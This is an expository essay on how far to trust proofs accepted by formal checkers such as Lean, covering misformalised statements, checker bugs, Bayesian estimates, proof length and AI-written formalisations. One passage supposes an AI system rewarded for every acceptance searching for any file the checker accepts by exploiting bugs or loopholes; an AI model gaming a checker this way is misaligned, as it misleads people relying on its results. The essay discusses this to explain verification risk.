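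AI systems are useful additional readers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, on 92 problems with known faults. It detected 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. The newer models that examined the *Annals* statements found mistakes the experts had missed. But an AI reader may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the statement. Lu and colleagues noticed that their reviewing agents, like their proving agents, gave too much weight to whether a file compiled.

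Listing the axioms behind a theorem takes one command and catches both added axioms and placeholders. It would have caught every faulty proof that Bodla and Yang found, but it doesn't catch a bad definition or an unwanted hypothesis. An author who needs an unproved result R can declare it as an axiom, which puts it on the list, or change the theorem from C to "if R, then C", which puts R in the statement instead. The second option presents the assumption more openly, but only to people who read the statement.

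A tool such as Comparator can confirm that the author has proved exactly the statement in a trusted file. Lu and colleagues prepared such a file, containing their main theorem and every definition it needs that isn't in Lean's standard mathematics library. Rute would like similar files for many open problems, so that anyone who claims a solution has a fixed target. He warns that the target may itself be formalised wrongly, in which case the comparison only confirms that both files contain the same mistake. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow added that the approach suits famous conjectures better than an ordinary lemma in a new paper, since few people will have studied the lemma's formal version and a typical referee can't easily judge it.

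Finally, readers can test a definition by proving consequences it should have. Someone who tried to prove that 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … has least period 3 under conditions H1 to H3 would fail immediately and discover the mistake. A single example that satisfies the conditions shows that they don't contradict each other. Browning and colleagues told their AI models to try special cases of both definitions and theorems. Readers can also prove that two definitions from different sources are equivalent, because the two sources are less likely to contain the same mistake.

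Testing a definition on individual cases can still miss an error. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number n > 1 that divides 2ⁿ − 2. Every prime passes this test, and the first non-prime to pass is 341, which is 11 × 31. Checking the definition against a list of the primes up to 300 would therefore reveal no error. Trying to prove it equivalent to the usual definition would reveal the error, because the proof would fail.

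### Proofs about programs and machines

A reader of a theorem about a program or a chip has to ask whether the statement captures what people want and whether the real program or chip behaves like the mathematical model in the proof.

The compression library lean-zip, which kirancodes tested in April 2026, illustrates both. Ten AI agents had built it and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem, so it is important that the library also has proofs about the compression format.

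To avoid influencing the test, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and let an AI agent attack the code without telling the agent that anyone had verified it. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the part of the program that opens ZIP archives. The proofs were correct, but none of them covered this part. That code did not check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file could list billions of gigabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

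The second was the memory fault in Lean's runtime, where the model behind the proofs did not match the machine. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then copy much more data into them.

Hardware can also depart from its model. Rapidly accessing some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones, so a program could break a rule that people had correctly proved from the chip's wiring and the normal behaviour of its transistors.

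Engineers can reduce this gap by extending the model. The Candle team, for example, carried their proof down to machine code. Each further layer removes an assumption but makes the final statement longer and harder to read. Engineers can also assume less. A proof that a reactor's controller is safe at every temperature between two limits doesn't require predicting the temperature, though it still assumes the thermometer is accurate. The lowest layer always describes a physical object, and engineers can only test that description by measurement.

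## What should you believe when a checker accepts something you were sure was false?

A checker's acceptance is strong evidence for a claim but not a guarantee, because a fault in the logic, the program or the formal statement can make the checker accept a false claim. How much acceptance should change a reader's mind depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how the author found the proof.

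An accepted proof has four possible explanations:

- The claim is true and the proof is valid.
- The logic is inconsistent, and the author has found a contradiction.
- The program has a bug, and the proof triggers it.
- The formal statement doesn't express the claim.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once the proof has been accepted. The reader estimates how likely each explanation was to occur and produce an acceptance, then divides each estimate by the sum of the estimates. The estimates for checkers below are invented for illustration, and their relative sizes matter more than their exact values.

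### A proof that 2 + 2 = 5

Suppose a stranger submits a file to a large proof assistant, which accepts a theorem displayed as 2 + 2 = 5.

| Explanation | Estimate beforehand | Probability after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is misformalised | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| The program has a bug | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| The logic is inconsistent | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 2 + 2 really is 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in a trillion |

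The exact value of the last estimate is hard to defend, but it makes little difference. Raising it to one in a million would still leave the probability below 0.1 per cent.

In the table, misformalisation is ten times as likely as a bug, which fits experience with honest users. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and Mark, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. If the reader had written the statement in bare Peano arithmetic, where it is hard to misread, a bug would be the more likely explanation.

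The reader can also run a test by appending the eleven-line refutation of 2 + 2 = 5 to the stranger's proof and asking the checker to accept 0 = 1. If the stranger had given the number 4 the name "5", the proof and the refutation would be about different numbers and the checker would reject the combination. If the checker accepts it, the reader can rule out misformalisation, and a bug is about 100,000 times as likely as an inconsistent logic. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, notes that people usually do the same to show that a fault in proof software is a real bug: they use it to prove a contradiction.

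### Open conjectures

Now suppose the claim is an open conjecture that the reader thinks is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, an honest author has a 20 per cent chance of finding a valid proof. If the author has no valid proof, the checker has a 0.11 per cent chance of accepting a bad one because of a bug or a misformalisation, as in the table.

1. The author finds a valid proof with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
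2. The author has no valid proof, but the checker accepts a bad one, with probability 0.9 × 0.0011, or about 0.001.
3. An accepted proof is therefore valid with probability 0.1/0.101, or about 99 per cent.

The chance that the conjecture is false is only about 0.5 per cent, because a bad proof can have a true conclusion.

By the same calculation, a reader who had been 99 per cent sure that the claim was false should also change their mind and give it a 65 per cent chance of being true.

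These figures assume an author who is trying to prove the theorem. A dishonest person, or an AI system whose developers rewarded it for every acceptance, might instead search for any file that the checker will accept. Bugs that an honest author would almost never trigger, like the ones behind the false Collatz disproof, then matter much more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the program has a bug such an author can find, and a 5 per cent chance that the statement has a loophole. If the author has no valid proof, the chance of a false acceptance is now 14.5 per cent.

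| Claim | Probability of truth beforehand | After an honest author's proof | After a search for anything acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible conjecture | 50% | 99.5% | 69% |
| Claim the reader was nearly sure was false | 1% | 65% | 2% |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Better software and a closer reading of the statement can restore much of the lost evidence. If they reduced the chances of a usable bug and of a loophole to 1 in 1,000 each, the 2 per cent in the table would rise to about 50 per cent.

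### Agreement between checkers

When several checkers accept a proof, you can multiply their error rates only if their errors are independent. The errors of Lean4Lean and the official Lean kernel are not independent, because the two share code. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when a hidden fault affects every test at once.

In their first example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy. Each test has a 30 per cent error rate, but one pot in a hundred is contaminated and tests positive 90 per cent of the time wherever it was made. After five positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British reaches about 95 per cent. Further positive results lower it, because an uncontaminated British pot would usually fail some of the tests, so an unbroken run of positives suggests contamination.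 After twenty positive results, the probability is only about 62 per cent.

Another of their examples is closer to proof checking. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Cryptographers repeat it with fresh random choices, and 64 repetitions reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory fault could flip a bit in the program and make it pass everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. If an adversary chooses the number, the chance of a false pass after k repetitions is then:

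4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

This never falls below p, however large k is, and p is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. Repeating the check more than about 21 times hardly helps. Error-correcting memory removes most of the problem.

The same kind of formula applies to checkers. Suppose an honest author's bad proof has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a fault that all the checkers share and, for each checker, a 9 in 100,000 chance of triggering a fault that only that checker has. One checker then accepts the proof about once in 10,000 times, and two both accept it about once in 100,000. A third makes almost no difference. Adding checkers doesn't reduce the 1 in 1,000 chance of misformalisation, since they all check the same statement. Going from one checker to three therefore lowers the total chance of error only from 1.1 to 1.01 in 1,000. Having another person read the statement would probably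 help more.

Unlike the positive tests on the pot, agreement between checkers isn't suspicious in itself, because a working checker should accept every valid proof. Disagreement doesn't always mean the proof is invalid. In Lean's tests, Lean4Lean rejected 7 of the 150 valid examples as well as all 97 invalid ones.

Repeating a check on the same software protects against random hardware faults. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Thomas Hales's estimate that about 40 memory errors would occur during a 77-hour calculation that used 64 gigabytes of memory to study a mathematical structure called E₈. People have repeated the calculation about five times with identical results, which is good evidence against a random error but not against a mistake in the program.

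### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a similar problem with estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

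Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Calling the catastrophe impossible has the same problem, since that conclusion also assumes a sound argument.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactivity, which nobody knew about, so he estimated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software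 used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

For a formal proof, the corresponding parts are the logic, the formal statement and the checking program. X now means that the claim is false. If all three parts are right, X is impossible, so the formula reduces to P(X | not A) P(not A). The reader has to estimate P(not A) after seeing what the checker accepted. That probability was about 1 per cent for the honestly proved conjecture, but it is practically 100 per cent for 2 + 2 = 5.

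A checked proof that a controller never opens a valve at the wrong time still leaves some risk that it will. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof is about the wrong property or an inaccurate model, and a 1 in 100 chance of failure in that case, the risk is 1 in 100,000. An engineer shouldn't treat that as zero, or even as one in a billion, and can reduce it by testing the controller or adding a mechanical stop.

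One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could be confident of anything. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that the conclusion rests on a mistake. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) supports this. It models mathematicians as reasoners who make random errors, and proves that several distinct lines of reasoning should raise belief in a theorem. Some very small probabilities are also well founded, such as those that lotteries depend on.

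The reasoning applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Bad proofs of true theorems

Gwern's essay applies this argument to mathematics, where errors are common. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport counted mistakes in 17 of 51 papers that one careful reviewer had examined. But Gwern takes some comfort in finding that flawed proofs of true theorems are much more common than false theorems. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, thought that most of the new results he saw were true, although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. According to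 Gian-Carlo Rota, she could repair every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that if one step in a thousand is wrong, a proof of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. They argue that mathematicians can still be justifiably confident, because a theorem usually has many connected supports, and the theorem's plausibility supports the steps in turn. A checker's reliability comes instead from using the same code on every line, so a proof that is twice as long isn't automatically twice as risky.

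Mathematicians' intuition can also fail. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a map defined by polynomials in complex variables is reversible everywhere if it is reversible close to every point. Gwern's essay mentions it as a notorious source of wrong proofs, three of them by one mathematician. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts, and several independent mathematicians verified it. People who had been confident of the conjecture were right to change their minds, especially since anyone can check the counterexample by calculation.

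Gwern's pattern is little help when an author will submit anything the checker accepts. Boas and Taussky-Todd were correcting people who chose their theorems with good judgement and wanted them to be true. An author who has found a bug can use it to prove any statement, so a bad proof from that author is no evidence for its conclusion.

### Could anything overturn 2 + 2 = 4?

The calculation gave 2 + 2 = 5 a tiny but nonzero probability. In his 2007 essay *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, the rationality and AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends leaving some room for doubt. A reader, Cihan Baran, had said he couldn't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, so perhaps his belief in it was unconditional.

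Yudkowsky couldn't conceive of a situation in which 2 + 2 = 4 was false, but he could describe one that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. He puts two earplugs next to two others and finds three, though none has disappeared. He also gets three when he pictures the sum in his head, and calculators and other people agree. He would conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was wrong, perhaps because his brain had a fault or somebody had tampered with it. He had learned the sum from observation, mental pictures and other people's agreement, so the same kinds of evidence could persuade him of a different answer, even though he considers the fact itself unconditional.

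Many philosophers would reply that arithmetic is known a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience. A child may need counters to learn what the symbols mean, but anyone who understands them can work out that 2 + 2 = 4. On this view, the earplugs prove nothing about arithmetic, just as nobody concludes that 2 + 2 = 1 when two drops of water merge with two others into one large drop.

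This answers the part of the story about the earplugs well, but not the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, the person also gets three when carefully adding 2 and 2 in their head, which is evidence that their reasoning is unreliable now or was before. Someone who learns that they have been drugged has a reason to doubt even a simple sum. A defender of a priori knowledge can accept this and still hold that a person with no such warning needs no evidence for 2 + 2 = 4.

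Standard probability theory fits Baran's view better. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower. But it would also give a probability of 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, including theorems nobody has proved yet. It describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of their beliefs, whereas people who need a checker have to allow for their own mistakes.

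A checker that accepted 2 + 2 = 5 would supply very little of the evidence in Yudkowsky's story. Counting, mental arithmetic and every other calculator would still give 4. Even a real contradiction in Peano arithmetic would probably not change anyone's mind about the sum. Viteri and DeDeo observe that a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 supports the axioms more than it settles doubts about the sum, and a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would likewise count against the axioms. Logicians would look for the faulty axiom, and might well start with induction, which the derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't use. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further in a passage Gwern quotes. He thought a contradiction in arithmetic would show only that an arithmetic containing one could still be very useful, and that people should then change their idea of the certainty they needed.

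## What is lost by setting aside everything unverified?

A reader who believes only what a checker has accepted will hold few false beliefs about mathematics but will miss many true ones. The checker will never accept some of these, because every consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Others have proofs that are too long to write down or that nobody has formalised yet, and some are supported by good evidence that isn't a proof. Some mathematicians also think that correct proofs are not the main thing mathematics produces.

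### Proofs too long to write down

Gödel's method of self-reference can produce a formal version of this sentence: "Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols." PA can prove it, but only at enormous length:

1. Suppose PA had a proof that short. A finite calculation could confirm it, so PA would also prove that the short proof exists, which contradicts the sentence.
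2. PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true.
3. PA can prove the sentence by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it.

By step 2, the proof in step 3 must have at least a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, steps 1 and 2 become a short proof of the same statement.

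Gödel announced a general theorem about proof lengths in 1936. It concerns a sequence of systems that starts with Peano arithmetic, which has variables for numbers only. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. For any of these systems and the next one up, there is no computable function f such that every theorem of the weaker system with an n-step proof in the stronger one also has a proof of at most f(n) steps in the weaker one (Buss, 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). Gödel never published a proof. Buss gave the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

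In 1987 George Boolos found an example that doesn't mention proofs at all. It has five premises:

- B1: f(n, 1) = s(1)
- B2: f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- B3: f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- B4: 1 has property D
- B5: if x has property D, so does s(x)

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D, where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))). If s(x) means the number after x, then f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos is a number with almost 20,000 digits. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

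The obvious proof starts from B4 and applies B5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). First-order logic, whose variables stand only for individual objects, allows no proof that is much shorter. Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system every derivation of the conclusion from these premises has at least f(4, 4) symbols, so nobody could write one down. Lemmas don't help, because the lemma needed is about all properties of the objects, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that first-order logic cannot express it.

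Second-order logic can do this with a proof about a page long. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. The set N of things that belong to every inductive set is itself inductive.

1. By B4 and B5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D.
2. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). This is because f(1, 1) = s(1) is in N, and if f(1, y) is in N, then so is f(1, s(y)) = s(s(f(1, y))).
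3. Suppose that for some n, f(n, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same is true of s(n), because f(s(n), 1) = s(1) is in N, and if f(s(n), y) is in N, then so is f(s(n), s(y)) = f(n, f(s(n), y)).
4. By steps 2 and 3, the numbers n for which f(n, y) is always in N form an inductive set, which therefore includes all of N.
5. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5), and by step 1 it has property D.

*Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) divides a version of this argument into fourteen lemmas, all of which Isabelle verified quickly. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave automated provers little more than a definition that covers membership of N. The provers found the lemmas themselves, and one finished in a few milliseconds.

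How long a proof must be depends on the checker. Lean, Isabelle and ZFC can reason about sets, so a checker for any of them will accept Boolos's short proof. Gödel's theorem implies that however strong a system of arithmetic is, some of its theorems will have much shorter proofs in a stronger one, and each move to a stronger system requires trusting more axioms. A reader who doubts those axioms can still accept that they imply the theorem, and this claim usually has a short proof too.

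### Labour and delay

Until recently, the main drawback of requiring verification was the human work involved. Thomas Hales started Flyspeck, the project to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, in 2003. He expected it to take about twenty person-years, and it finished in 2014. In December 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't sure of a difficult part of the argument. In the resulting Liquid Tensor Experiment, volunteers confirmed the part he doubted in about six months and the full theorem in July 2022. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) calls this "a big public relations win" for Lean.

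The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of the length of a formal proof to that of the human one. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow suspects that this factor is very large in his own field, which would explain why people had formalised so little of it. A commenter there reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines.

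AI systems have since taken over most of the work. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists an early case from October 2025, when an AI-written Lean proof settled one of Paul Erdős's problems. In May 2026 ChatGPT produced a counterexample to another Erdős conjecture. Kevin Buzzard's blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that the company Logical Intelligence formalised the argument within a week, but assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes over 100 pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had a complete version, with 1.2 million lines of Lean that an AI model had written in three weeks.

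In August, agents running Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Buzzard had been leading a project to do this since 2024, and people had expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Lean's main mathematics library, and produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and gave occasional advice about priorities. The final check used Comparator and nanoda.

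The agents underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they finished it that evening.

A month later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours and that formalising and checking it took another 17. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours. That is 800 hours a page, twenty times his figure of 40 hours for a textbook page. Comparing his estimate with 17 hours exaggerates the reduction in total work, since many agents may have worked at once, but the formalisation took far less human labour.

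| Result | Informal proof | Delay before a complete formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 31 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 16 years |
| Densest sphere packing in 8 dimensions | 2016 | 10 years |
| Counterexample to an Erdős conjecture | May 2026 | About 5 weeks |
| Answer to a question of Grothendieck's | July 2026 | 4 hours |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 17 hours |

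The third row is Maryna Viazovska's result. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes how mathematicians and AI tools formalised it together. Some new results are now published with a formal proof, so there is no delay. OpenAI published ten such results on 1 August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

The strict policy therefore delays a result by a few hours or weeks when its authors have a strong AI system and want a formal proof. A large computing budget helps but isn't always necessary. Researchers at Anthropic formalised Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days with three ordinary consumer subscriptions. But most of the existing literature is still unchecked, and a strict reader has to do without it until somebody formalises it.

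Waiting for a proof to be checked can also be the right decision. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. About two months into the review, a referee's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Mathematicians often work with statements they believe but can't prove. They may show that a conclusion follows from a conjecture, and a checker can confirm that proof, but it can't provide the reasons for believing the conjecture. For example, many results in computer science assume that P ≠ NP. A reader who trusts only checked proofs can accept "if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves this problem" but can't conclude that looking for one is a waste of time.

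Calculations can also suggest what is true. Buzzard (2025) describes how the young Peter Swinnerton-Dyer ran a valve-era Cambridge computer for whole nights to count the solutions of equations such as y² = x³ + x + 37 modulo small primes. These counts led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, later one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A strict reader can treat such evidence as a reason to look for a proof, but relying on it for more is dangerous. Pólya's conjecture, for example, first fails above 900 million.

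With randomised tests, we can calculate the risk of error. The Miller–Rabin test determines whether an odd number n is prime:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random number a from 1 to n − 1.
3. Calculate the remainders of aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on, up to the power (n − 1)/2, when divided by n.
4. Pass n if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is n − 1. Otherwise n is composite.

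A prime n always passes because aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1. Repeatedly taking square roots of aⁿ⁻¹ therefore gives either 1 every time or n − 1 at some point.

The composite number 341 satisfies the faulty definition of a prime discussed earlier. Since 340 = 2² × 85, the remainders for a = 2 are 32 and 1. The first remainder isn't 1 and neither remainder is 340, so 341 is composite.

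Some choices of a fail to expose a composite number. For n = 9, the choices 1 and 8 fail to expose it and the other six succeed. Michael Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the choices fail, which is the fraction for 9. If the choices are independent, a composite passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in 10²⁴ for 40 rounds.

The chance that a composite number passes 40 rounds is at most 4⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a number that has passed is composite is different, because it also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers of about 1,024 binary digits, roughly one in 355 is prime. If we pick one at random and it passes 40 rounds, the odds that it is composite are at most 354 × 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 3 in 10²².

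A hardware fault is far more likely than an error by the random test. Gunn and colleagues' estimate of the probability of a memory fault in such a program over a month is about 300 billion times the bound on the test's error probability after 40 rounds. A computer that checks a formal proof can also suffer memory faults, so replacing the random test with a proof would hardly make the answer more reliable.

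The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject such evidence, because a test with a tiny known error rate is a better way to get true beliefs than a long proof that is quite likely to contain a mistake. Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that a proof should be "transferable", meaning that readers can use it to come to know the result themselves without taking the author's word for anything (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*).

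The number 9 illustrates Easwaran's point. An author could truthfully report that 9 passed the test with a = 8. The report is evidence that 9 is prime only if the author chose 8 at random, but the calculation doesn't show whether they did. A derivation avoids this problem because its validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it.

The difference Easwaran identifies matters only when readers rely on somebody else's test. Readers who choose their own random numbers don't need to trust the author, and for them Fallis's argument is convincing. Strict readers don't have to give up primes of this size anyway, since programs can quickly produce checkable proofs that these numbers are prime.

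### Probabilities for unproved statements

Standard probability theory is little help with an open conjecture, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a different method, called logical induction.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. Each day a program adds more proved theorems to a list, and traders, which are all reasonably fast programs, buy and sell shares.

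A trader's shares have a value under each assignment of true or false to the statements that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that no trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists. Their algorithm combines the strategies of more and more traders and finds prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

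Suppose a fast program can write down a series of statements that are all provable, but whose proofs take very long to find. If the statements' prices stayed well below a dollar, a trader could make unlimited winnings by buying every one. The prices must therefore approach a dollar, and they can do so long before the proofs appear. If a statement is independent, its price settles strictly between zero and one dollar.

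The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorem describes only what happens eventually, so nobody can use them to judge how likely a particular conjecture is today. But the theorem gives a precise sense in which some probabilities for unproved statements are better than others.

### Understanding

Weatherall and Wolfson think that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They quote the Fields medalist William Thurston, who thought the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the proof didn't help them. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

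Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that reveals whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster, because mathematicians develop most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

Some false claims have been productive. While founding algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré wrongly asserted that every three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) is a sphere. A proof checker would have rejected his argument. He later found a counterexample and reformulated the claim as the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and its generalisations led to four Fields Medals and a million-dollar prize, though Grigori Perelman declined both his medal and the prize.

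These are good reasons to keep reading unchecked mathematics, which the strict policy allows because it restricts only what readers believe. Topologists could have learned from Poincaré's methods without accepting his false claim, and they would have lost nothing by knowing earlier that it was false.

Checking can also improve understanding. Buzzard gave one company's formalisation tool an AI-written account of some theory he needed, and the tool produced an explicit counterexample to one of the account's claims. Buzzard had read the account and missed the mistake.

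The more serious danger is that people stop trying to understand results once a checker has accepted them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of a related problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. An author who has a formal proof would still have to make the video, and even a good explanation wouldn't show that the theorem is correct.

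### Knowing what to prove

Yudkowsky considered a machine that does nothing except prove, in ZF set theory, theorems that people have chosen in advance. A simple verifier checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid. In a dialogue about this machine, one speaker accepts that it might be safe but argues that it would do little to make advanced AI safe. Researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they needed, and most of their work was finding the right thing to state. The machine might have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but it would have advanced theirs by perhaps a week or a month.

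*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* contains twenty suggestions, including an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers, a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a chatbot that is provably helpful and honest, and a profitable way to trade shares. The oracle in the list accepts questions about as precise as an Olympiad problem and translates them into formal language itself.

Commenters objected that this assumes away the difficulty, because a theorem prover normally needs a formal statement and nobody has a formal definition of "helpful" or "honest". The author conceded that only two or three of the uses were likely to be practical before AI systems far surpass people, and wrote that the list was meant only to refute the claim that provers would be no help at all.

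The list succeeds in that limited aim. Encryption and the Collatz conjecture are good examples because people can state precisely what they want. Software engineers also often have exact specifications. But Yudkowsky's argument still applies to fields where the main problem is finding the right definitions. Asking the machine to also suggest theorems would help, but it would give a clever machine influence over what people study. A checker can't detect that a true theorem is irrelevant, or that a definition leaves out what people care about.

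### What trust adds

A reader who trusts an accurate AI system can prove things that the system itself never will. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, establish this with three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
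- It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can meet all three. In the simplest version, a system A takes any program and eventually gives an answer about whether it stops. Let G be a program that runs A on G itself, then runs forever if A answers that G stops, and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

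1. If A answered that G stops, G would run forever and the answer would be wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it doesn't give that answer.
3. G therefore stops.

People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Training an improved system to handle G doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write another program that refers to the improved system. Replacing certainty with probability doesn't help either, since Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar theorem for systems whose stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones.

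This affects strict readers too. Suppose A spends up to a year looking for a PA derivation that a given program stops, and answers yes only if a checker accepts one. Somebody who believes PA's axioms will trust A and can immediately conclude that G stops, but a reader who waits for A's approval will never reach that conclusion.

Setting aside everything unverified loses less than it seems to. The short argument that G stops assumes that A is accurate, but a checker can still accept the claim that if A is accurate, then G stops. G does stop, after little more than a year, and a record of its run can be turned into an ordinary derivation, though one too long for A to find in time. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem makes the same trade-off exact for problems with a time limit. A short argument that relies on trust can settle a question on which an accurate system would need almost the entire time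 limit.

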